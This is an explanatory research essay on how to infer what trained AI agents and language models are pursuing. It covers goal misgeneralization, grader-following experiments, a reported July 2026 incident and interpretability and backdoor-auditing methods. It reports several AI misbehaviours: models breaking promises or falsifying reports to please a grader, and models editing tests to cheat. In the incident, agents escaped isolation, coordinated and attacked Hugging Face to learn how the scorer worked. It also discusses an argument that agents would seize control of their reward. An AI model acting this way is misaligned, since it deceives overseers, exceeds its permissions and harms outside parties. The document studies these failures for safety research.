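Counting coins is a poor way to measure the problem, because an agent that just runs right will hit some of them by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may only have been better at staying alive. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

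"Move right" and "go to the wall" also coincided in training. Langosco and colleagues separated them by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, which supports "move right" as the goal.

The training method used two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future reward and helps train the actor. The critic's predictions were highest at the wall, and adding a coin to the picture made no discernible difference to them. Inferring the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have given "go to the wall", which is the wrong description of what the agent does. Descriptions of the agent's actions can only be tested against the actor's behaviour, because the critic doesn't choose actions.

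It may also be wrong to say that the agent preferred the end of the level to the coin. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

A few exceptions in training can be enough to prevent the failure. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent whose training coins were spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. But it is hard to predict how much variation an agent will need. When Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, it learned to go to the corner. After they began to vary the cheese's position, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear anywhere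 in quite a large region.

The correlate can also be a means to the intended outcome. In a third game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests. An agent that collected keys only to open chests would have stopped once it had enough, but this one went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons that showed, in the corner of the screen, how many keys it was carrying.

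### Different preferences from the same training

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests it had learned to pursue yellow things more than lines.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the comparison had favoured the gem because the agent saw a shrunken picture, in which the line was invisible about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. They drew new objects in pure colours and used smaller mazes, which cut training time from about 40 hours to 40 minutes and let them train more than 1,000 agents.

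They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the mazes it trains on. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Most agents still navigated the maze well. Like Reynolds's two pigeons, agents given the same training ended up with opposite preferences.

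Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to the agents receiving each picture as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line from either grid. An agent that relies on the red grid cannot detect a green line and goes to the yellow gem, while one that relies on the green grid can detect both objects. This explains why some agents choose the gem, but not why others choose the line. If the colours are pure, the gem and the line are equally bright in the green grid, so an agent using only that grid could tell them apart only by shape. Shape may therefore have mattered after all when colour did not decide the choice.

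The paper's results are consistent with this. An agent's preference between a green line and a red line indicates which grid it relies on, and that preference accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, which colour alone does not easily explain.

Some preferences were very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly skilled and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A researcher who trained ten such agents would have about a 2% chance of getting one like it.

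Such agents do not generally prefer colour either. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one target and then on another. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and found that shape usually had more influence than colour. Agents often remained attracted to features of the first target after the second stage of training, even if the second target lacked them. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and the second target's new feature less. Reversing the order of the stages could then change an agent's final preferences considerably. Brown and Young trained only one agent on each sequence, so the difference between any two agents may be partly due to the seed, but the general patterns come from many agents.

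### Whether any goal fits

The question of which goal an agent has assumes that it has one. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a score for each agent and predicting the agent's choices from

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If three objects have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose the first over the second and the second over the third 73% of the time each, and the first over the third 88% of the time. No set of scores could fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agents chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents' choices were therefore mostly consistent, although their training had not required consistency between objects they had never seen together.

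Langosco and colleagues' formal definition similarly compares how probable a whole sequence of moves is if the agent is trying to reach some goal with how probable it is if the agent is a "device" that follows fixed rules without one. They calculated the probability that an agent was goal-directed in a small grid, where each square was a possible goal. It was above 99.9% for an agent that went to the target's old position and 6.7% for one that got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and its result depends on how probable one considers each goal before seeing any moves.

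### What choices can reveal about a reward

Suppose a tester knows what an agent would do in every possible situation. Even this would not determine the reward that its choices maximise. Let s be the current situation, or state, and s′ the next one. Let γ be the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, with zero for states that end the task. Now add

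γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every step. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the best policies unchanged, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions.

For example, suppose an agent moves from A to B and then from B to a goal, with γ = 0.9, Φ(B) = 5 and Φ = 0 elsewhere.

| Step | Original reward | Amount added | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
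| B to goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −4 |

The *return* from A, or discounted total reward, is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original reward and 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 under the new one, because the bonus for entering B cancels the discounted penalty for leaving it. The same happens at every state the agent passes through on a longer route, so the new reward changes the return only by subtracting Φ for the starting state, which is zero at A. If the agent starts at B, the return falls from 1 to −4, but the return for every other route from B also falls by 5, so the best route is unchanged.

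The first reward suggests that the agent is trying to reach the goal, and the second suggests that it is trying to reach B and avoid the goal. A tester could try to decide between them by adding an exit at B that ends the task. If the exit gives zero reward in both cases, an agent pursuing the first reward will go on to the goal, since 1 is more than 0, and an agent pursuing the second will leave, since 0 is more than −4. But under the second reward, the formula can be applied to the exit too, which makes the exit worth −5. Going on to the goal is then better by 1 under both rewards. The test can therefore rule out the second reward with a zero-reward exit, but it can't rule out a version that applies the formula to every step.

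If an agent always takes the best action, its choices show which action is at least as good as the others, but not by how much. If its choices are partly random and follow Brown and Young's equation, their frequencies also show the differences between the scores. Adding 10 to every score would not change the frequencies, so the tester cannot tell whether the agent likes all the objects or dislikes them all. The inferred size of the differences also depends on how random the tester assumes the choices are. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour because it makes all actions equally good, so the tester needs some assumption to exclude it.

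Langosco and colleagues cite a distinction from Amin and Singh's work on inferring rewards from behaviour. *Representational* unidentifiability arises when two rewards rank all policies in the same way, as when one is twice the other. The rewards in the table are an example. A perfect agent for one would also be perfect for the other, but they might still produce different agents, because training rarely finds the best policy and an early bonus at B can guide it. *Experimental* unidentifiability arises when two rewards favour the same behaviour in the situations observed so far but would favour different behaviour in others. The coin and the end of the level are an example, so moving the coin can separate them.

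### The number on the box and the number in the camera

An agent that learns where its reward comes from has a similar identification problem, which Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne described in a 2022 paper on advanced agents and their rewards. In their example, a box has a screen that shows a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the screen, and the agent's reward is the number the camera sees. In the *distal* model of reward, the number on the box determines the reward, while in the *proximal* model, the number that reaches the camera does. As long as the camera has a clear view of the box, every reward the agent receives fits both models.

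The agent can test the distal model against the proximal model by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 1. The reward will be 1, because it comes from the camera.

An agent that planned to maximise its total reward would have a reason to try this even if it thought the proximal model unlikely. With 1,000 steps left, discovering that the paper works would gain it about 600 reward. At a probability of 1%, the expected gain is 6, while using one step for the test would lose it at most 1. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably run such a test and then try to take control of whatever supplies its reward.

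Their conclusion assumes that the agent can think of both models, doesn't start with a strong bias towards the distal one, loses little by running the test and can interfere with the signal. It also assumes that the agent plans to maximise reward. If training instead produces an agent that pursues tidy rooms or working programs, finding out how the camera works gives it no reason to cover the lens.

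### Whether training makes reward the goal

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that training usually won't produce agents whose main goal is reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward when it can either get the reward or complete the task, but not both.

The argument starts from what reward does during training. REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods covered by the essay, changes the network's weights θ after an action a in state s by

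Δθ = αR∇ log π(a | s),

where R is the reward that followed, α is a small constant and π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to that action. The gradient points in the direction that makes the action more likely, and R determines how far the weights move. The network may never receive R as an input. If an agent earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever processing led it to do so, which is probably processing about rubbish and bins.

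Turner argues that training selects for everything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for reward itself. This is his answer to the common objection that selecting for high reward should produce agents that seek it. If the goal is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects earns as much as one that seeks reward. If the agent always works in a blue room, blue walls accompany reward too, but nobody expects the agent to develop a desire for them. Turner also points out that evolution selected for reproductive success without making humans care mainly about having as many descendants as possible.

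This reply works only while reward and the intended outcome coincide. Suppose the grader rejects the right answer on 5% of tasks, but accepts some wrong answer on each of them. An agent that seeks right answers will score 95%, while one that seeks the grader's approval can score 100%, so training favours the second. Training on a broader range of tasks may also favour agents that pursue reward. The essay itself considers the possibility that an agent trained on mazes and sonnets could use thoughts about reward in both, while thoughts about walls or rhymes would help in only one.

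Critics also object that a training method with no goal of its own can produce an agent that responds to reward. Suppose the left of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. A network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever, and if someone swaps the rewards, it keeps pulling the left one until further training changes its weights. A network with a memory and a record of its past rewards, trained while the rewards swap from time to time, learns to switch levers after a few zeros. Once trained, it can switch without any change to its weights, so reward is now an input feature that drives its choices. This shows that the training method doesn't determine what the trained agent responds to, but "pull whichever lever has been giving reward" describes the network as well as "maximise reward" does.

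In 2023 Turner limited the essay's claims to methods that train the policy directly without planning. In a later post, under the name TurnTrout, he withdrew one of its arguments, which assumed that an agent would learn to value other things before it knew about reward. A language model has already read about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reward-seeking thoughts from the start. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

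The later post also argues that "reward hacking" refers to two different behaviours. In *specification gaming*, an agent finds an unintended way to score well, for example by writing a program that contains the expected answers to the tests. In *reward optimisation*, the agent tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that calculates it. Turner says almost all the reward hacking people have observed is specification gaming, and cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

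That result is good evidence that the model had no strong tendency to alter the recorded number in that setting. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model was pursuing a grader's approval, because a model can do that without tampering. Turner acknowledges that nobody has good data on reward optimisation without tampering, since different motives can lead to the same actions.

Turner's published prediction has a similar gap. It would be wrong only if a system chose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time and also tried to influence the reward signal itself. A model could always give graders what they liked, regardless of what its developers wanted, without proving the prediction wrong.

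### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether models follow the grader when its preferences conflict with other people's. They did not simply state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve them or recognise a test. In one such trial, a model decided to follow the users' preference because it thought graders would reward this.

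They instead fine-tuned models on invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. One set of about 4,600 documents might imply that OpenAI's grader rewards single quotation marks in code, and a second set might imply that OpenAI's leadership wants double ones. They trained another copy of the model on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted, but never showed a model acting on either preference, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

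Earlier trials had shown why the preferences had to conflict. The team had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European Union law required a certain coding style. The model adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership must support the law. Similarly, a model might follow the grader's preference because it assumes that users share it. Documents saying that users have the opposite preference rule out this explanation.

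For a coding feature f, such as single quotation marks, the measure is

logit R(grader wants f, other party does not) − logit R(other party wants f, grader does not),

where R is the rate at which the model uses f and logit R = ln[R / (1 − R)]. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. Using logits allows fair comparisons between features that are common and features that are rare.

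To check the method, the team trained three copies of an openly available model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party. The exception was the copy trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, and the training may have been too weak to overcome this.

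The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved copies) from a training run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run focused on capabilities and had no safety training, so the results don't describe the released o3. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly. Their choices between users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little, so they had not simply become more responsive to documents about any authority. But the increase was small and inconsistent on two of the four sets that the team examined most closely.

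Another experiment made the model choose between completing a task and being honest. The model first had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then complete the task only by breaking that promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards completed tasks while the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
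|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. If the model at the late checkpoint had followed the leadership, it would have broken the promise more often in the right-hand column, where the leadership wants completed tasks. With about 300 runs per rate, chance cannot explain the result at the late checkpoint. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

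The late model's rate was already close to 87% before it had seen any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore hardly changed its behaviour, but it nearly stopped breaking the promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty. One would expect this from a model that already acted as if graders rewarded completion. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, perhaps because they all discussed honesty.

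A further check used two models trained by Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, which had learned to cheat on coding problems by editing the tests instead of solving the problems. When the grader's preferences about one coding feature changed, the first cheating model's use of that feature changed by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For the second cheating model, the figures were 15 and 2.

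Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that one set of documents may have been more convincing than another, which would bias the comparison between the grader and other parties. They argue that this cannot explain an increase between checkpoints trained on the same documents. A null result would be hard to interpret, because the model might not have recalled the documents during the task. The evidence that reinforcement learning increases grader-following comes from a single training run.

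### Approval as an end or as a means

A model may follow its grader because it values approval for its own sake, or because approval helps it get something else. For example, a model with some other goal might seek a high score because it expects this to prevent retraining that would change the goal. Both kinds of model would break the promise if they believed the grader rewards completion, and keep it if they believed the grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues therefore count both as reward-seeking and do not claim to tell them apart.

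The table shows the behaviour expected of agents that each have a single aim, if they believe what they learn about their situation and can act on it.

| Aim | Grader's preference changes | Grader's verdict has no consequences | Agent can alter the recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended outcome | No change | No change | Leaves it alone |
| Approval for its own sake | Follows the grader | Follows the grader | Leaves it alone |
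| Approval to avoid retraining | Follows the grader | Ignores the grader | Alters it if that prevents retraining |
| Recorded score | Follows the grader | Follows the grader if there is still a score | Alters it |

The document experiments tested only the first of these changes, so they are evidence against the agent pursuing the intended outcome but don't distinguish among the other three aims.

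A tester has to break the connection between ends and means to tell them apart, as the surplus keys did in the game with chests. One could train two copies of a model on different sets of documents, which describe the same grader preferences but differ on whether the grader's verdicts affect training. A model that follows the grader only to avoid retraining should stop when told that the verdicts have no effect. But it might continue because it doubts the documents or has formed a habit, and a model that values approval might stop too, if it values only verdicts that affect training. The result would therefore change how likely each explanation is, but wouldn't settle which is correct.

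### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face were after

Investigators faced the same question outside an experiment in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

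In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's account that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the records and concluded in August that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and not by stealing answers (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

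There are good reasons to prefer METR's account. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and the test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are. The agents had also worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they had little need for an answer key. They held back because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, and they hoped Hugging Face's data would show how the check worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not included such a check. The agents' behaviour therefore depended on what they believed about the grader, as in the document experiments.

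An agent that wanted only to solve its task as intended would have had no reason to look for a way to make an impossible task pass. But the pursuit of its own score doesn't explain everything either, because some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. METR attributes the decision to join the attack partly to a general inclination to help other agents. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training to collaborate might be responsible, but METR did not investigate this. Even if the agents wanted to understand the scorer, that was a means to a passing score, and the records don't show whether they valued the score itself.

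METR's account of the motive is also less firm than its account of what happened. Three investigators had six days to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that about 5% of the agents also ran on. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The evidence about motives also comes largely from the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal why they acted. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

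Nobody tested the explanation by changing what the agents believed. One could run them again in a sealed copy of the environment, tell half of them that any correct flag will pass, and see whether those agents still try to break in. METR could not do this with the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack. Someone could still run a smaller version of the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

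## Scoring a written description, including the model's own

Most claims about what drives a model are descriptions in words, including METR's account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. To test a description, a tester gives it to a person or another language model that has not seen the responses, asks for predictions of the model's behaviour on inputs that weren't used to write the description, and counts the mistakes. The counting needs care because the behaviours people most want to describe are often rare.

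### Precision and recall

Suppose a model refuses 100 of 10,000 prompts, and somebody proposes that it refuses prompts about medicines.

| | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About medicines | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Not about medicines | 10 | 9,790 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

*Precision* is the share of matching prompts that the model refuses, 90/200, or 45%. *Recall* is the share of refused prompts that the description matches, 90/100, or 90%. *Accuracy* is the share of all prompts that the description predicts correctly, (90 + 9,790)/10,000, or 98.8%. The description "it never refuses" has a higher accuracy, 99%, although its recall is zero, so accuracy is the wrong measure for a rare response. F1, the score that Antoun and colleagues gave their trigger detectors, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The first description has an F1 of 0.60 and the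 second has an F1 of 0.

Precision also depends on the mix of test prompts. If the tester used 100 refused prompts and only 100 of the answered ones, chosen at random, the description would match 90 of the refused prompts and about one of the answered ones. Its precision would be 99%, although more than half of its predicted refusals would be wrong in ordinary use.

A description should be scored on both precision and recall, because a bad description can be perfect on either one. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of pets and is tested on two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" has perfect recall but only 50% precision because it includes the three animals that aren't pets, while "dog" has perfect precision but lower recall because it misses the cat. Researchers often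 show people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the description fits. This measures only recall, so "pet" and "animal" would score equally well.

Oikarinen and Weng's team tested 18 measures by deleting half the correct labels or adding wrong ones to see whether the score fell. Only five passed, including F1 and the ordinary correlation coefficient. They consider passing necessary, but not sufficient, for a measure to be reliable.

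### Descriptions of 307,200 neurons

The first large attempt to automate this work described single neurons, so the descriptions were used to predict a neuron's activity rather than the model's output. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activity on each token of some text, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description using the neuron's activity on them.

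Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, gave a stricter test to 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put each one in a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered them. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron was described as responding to days of the week, but it activated on "Wednesday" and did not activate on "Thursday".

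Both results can be right, because the original score used only ten texts per neuron, five that activated it most and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000". The descriptions "the year 2000" and "the years 2000 and 2001" make the same prediction for every text that doesn't mention 2001. If one text in 1,000 mentions it, the chance that five random texts include one is

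1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%.

The two descriptions will therefore nearly always get the same score. But if the tester writes ten sentences containing "2000" and ten containing "2001", the first description is never wrong, while the second has a precision of 50%.

Chosen cases like these are called *adversarial*. To find them, a tester can write inputs that the description covers but its author may not have considered, collect responses that the description fails to cover, or look for inputs on which it disagrees with a rival description. Because the tester picked these inputs to cause errors, the error rate on them doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use, so both rates are worth reporting. If the tester then revises the description, it needs to be tested on new inputs, for the same reason that a candidate chosen after seeing the answers did.

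Some descriptions are too vague to be proved wrong. More than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions contain the words "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. Whoever writes the test sentences has to decide, and the score depends partly on that decision.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the described neurons affected the model's output, by swapping their activity between prompts such as "The year after 2000 is" and "The year after 2023 is". On most tasks, neurons picked by their descriptions had about as much effect as neurons picked at random.

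### High scores without reading the description

Later researchers mostly describe the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a reissue of Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found that descriptions of the features predicted new activity significantly better than descriptions of the neurons did. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), scoring costs fell by a factor of about 150 when researchers used open models and asked them only whether a feature was active in a text, not how active it was on each token.

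In a variant called fuzzing, the scorer sees a text with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The language models that did the scoring had a *balanced accuracy* (the average of their accuracy on active and on inactive examples) of 0.838. If a description were right 84% of the time on each kind of example and the feature were active in 1% of ordinary texts, only about 5% of the texts that the description picked out would activate the feature.

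Chen also found that simple rules could beat these scores without using the descriptions. The software had cut most of the active examples so that the strongest activity fell on the middle token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979. The stored runs don't record the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version had been used. A second rule, which only counts the marks and depends less on that inference, scored 0.969. The 2023 data have a similar flaw, because each file lists the texts with the strongest activity first. On 400 of those neurons, predicting activity throughout the first five texts gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions.

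A score of 0.838 is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a description is good. This doesn't show that the scorers took the shortcut, since they rarely agreed with the middle-token rule in the few examples where it gave the wrong answer. Chen proposes reporting the best score that a rule can get without the description, and the scorer's result when it is given a description of another feature. On ordinary text cut at random places, the better of two scorers reached a correlation of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The descriptions were clearly informative, but a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in activity.

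A description can easily outscore a wrong one chosen at random. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that one description can fit many features, even if each feature is well defined. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a harder test, which includes texts where the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. It also uses separate articles for writing descriptions and for testing them, and has two language models test each other's descriptions.

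Another approach is to have a language model write new texts from the description and check whether they activate the feature, as *SAEExplainer* (2026) does in one of its tests. This measures precision but not recall, so the description "the year 2000" would pass even if the feature responds to every year.

### Do models mention the hints they use?

A language model can also describe its own behaviour. Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, but this reasoning can leave out things that drove the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and checking whether the reasoning mentioned the hints that changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*, a follow-up with 12 openly available models.

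Young used the same six kinds of hint on 498 questions. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer, for instance by saying that a Stanford professor believed it, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, or that the automated grader expected it. A hint counted as influential if adding it changed the model's answer to the suggested one. The five kinds of text hint were influential 10,276 times. A language model then judged whether the reasoning had depended on the hint.

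The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The overall rate was 79.4% when the hint was a stolen answer key and 35.5% when it was an answer the model had supposedly given earlier.

These rates vary between studies and judging methods. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference. A second judging procedure, which accepted certain key phrases and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of judges, raised the overall rate to 82.6%. For the professor hint, the rate rose from 53.9% to 97.3%, because a phrase such as "the professor believes" counted as acknowledgement regardless of what the model did with that belief.

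The researchers know which hints mattered because they added them and watched the answer change, but they ran each version only once, so some answers may have changed by chance. The weakest of the six hints, moving the suggested answer to the first position, appeared to influence the answer in 186 of 5,976 runs. If chance changed as many answers with the "earlier answer" hint, it would account for 186 of that hint's 650 cases, and the acknowledgement rate in the rest could be about 50%.

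A model could also get a perfect score without being able to identify what influenced its answers. The hint is in the prompt, so a model that cited every hint as a reason for its answer would be right in every case where the hint had mattered. The published rate measures recall. Measuring precision would also require counting how often models cite a hint that made no difference.

By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning mentioned the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did, so a reader who sees only the final answer learns even less. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but a short answer may leave out reasons of every kind.

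Planted hints are also unusual. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) works without them and looks for inconsistencies, such as a model that gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies each with different reasoning. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful. An inconsistency shows that at least one of the justifications is flawed, but not what caused the answer. The promise experiment needed no testimony, because it changed what the model believed about its grader and counted broken promises.

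### Asking a model about its backdoor

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, asked fine-tuned models about behaviour they had learned from examples. The models could sometimes tell that they had a backdoor without seeing its trigger, but they usually could not name the trigger. The researchers could check the answers because they had trained the backdoors in. A yes-or-no answer can easily be right by luck, or because the model says yes to any such question, so it is weak evidence unless similar models without a backdoor answer differently. A model is much less likely to name an arbitrary trigger correctly by luck.

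Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, report that Betley's team attributed the failure to the direction of training. A model that has learned to produce harmful text after a trigger has not necessarily learned to produce the trigger when asked about harmful text. Adding reversed examples, with the response before the prompt, had helped large models such as GPT-4o, but it hardly helped in Shen's tests on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Shen's team scored each guess at the trigger from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the planted one, and kept the best score. Even with 200 guesses, the two models scored only 0.02 and 0.042.

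They then added reinforcement learning. The model proposes a trigger, the software adds it to ten prompts, and the reward depends on how often the bad behaviour follows, with a bonus for short triggers. After this training, the best of five guesses scored between 0.54 and 1.00 across five backdoors.

The guesses were usually right, but this isn't good evidence of self-knowledge, because the model may have found the trigger by searching. With 100 prompts, eight guesses per prompt and ten passes through the data, it had about 8,000 attempts, and the reward indicated which ones worked. To check, one could have a clean model make the guesses and test them on the backdoored model. If the clean model needed far more attempts, the backdoored model's own training must have helped.

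Where a working trigger comes from may not matter to a defender. The lowest score understates the result, because the planted trigger was one character repeated ten times and the model proposed five repeats, which also worked. In the model trained to write insecure code, Shen and colleagues found many ordinary phrases that had the same effect as the planted trigger, which agrees with the earlier evidence that strings other than the planted one also work as triggers.

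### Models trained to describe other models

One can train a second model to read the suspect model's internal activity instead of asking the suspect model itself. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used about a million examples to train language models to take another model's activity as input and answer questions about it in words. They tested these oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets, so the right answers were known.

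Twenty of the models each had a secret word, which they hinted at but never stated. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that also looked inside the model. Random guessing can't explain this, because there are thousands of possible words. In another test the secret was the user's gender, so a random guess would be right half the time. In a third test, the models followed hidden instructions, which the oracle identified 59% of the time, against 52% for the earlier method.

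*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may also answer correctly by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activity and inferring the answer from that text, as a person could after reading the prompt. This can't explain correct answers about the secret words, because those words never appeared in the text. It is harder to rule out for the hidden instructions, which appeared in the prompt in encoded form.

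In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a language model, then trained a single small set of additional weights, the adapter, that makes any of the copies describe its own behaviour. They tested it on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that have hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, and were trained not to disclose them. An automated investigator with the adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of cases, compared with 53% with the next best tool.

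The investigator had ten guesses per model and succeeded if any was right. AuditBench has only 14 behaviours, each in four models, so an investigator who knew the list and always submitted the same ten would score 71% without examining anything. The real investigator did not have the list, and every tool had the same number of guesses, so the comparison between tools is fair. But the 59% success rate again measures recall. If the ten guesses are different, at least nine are wrong, so precision is at most 10%.

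The adapter was also tested on nine models that answered harmful requests written in cipher. Its reports, reduced to five guesses per model, included compliance with harmful requests 57.8% of the time. All nine models had this fault, so always guessing it would have been right every time. To interpret the figure, we need to know how often the adapter reports this fault in models that don't have it.

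Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that false reports are common. When the adapter is applied to a model with none of the planted behaviours, it tends to describe behaviours from its own training examples. For two models trained to underperform on purpose, it reported this kind of behaviour in 33% of responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that had other faults. One such response is therefore weak evidence, but a consistently higher rate over many responses is a reason to investigate.

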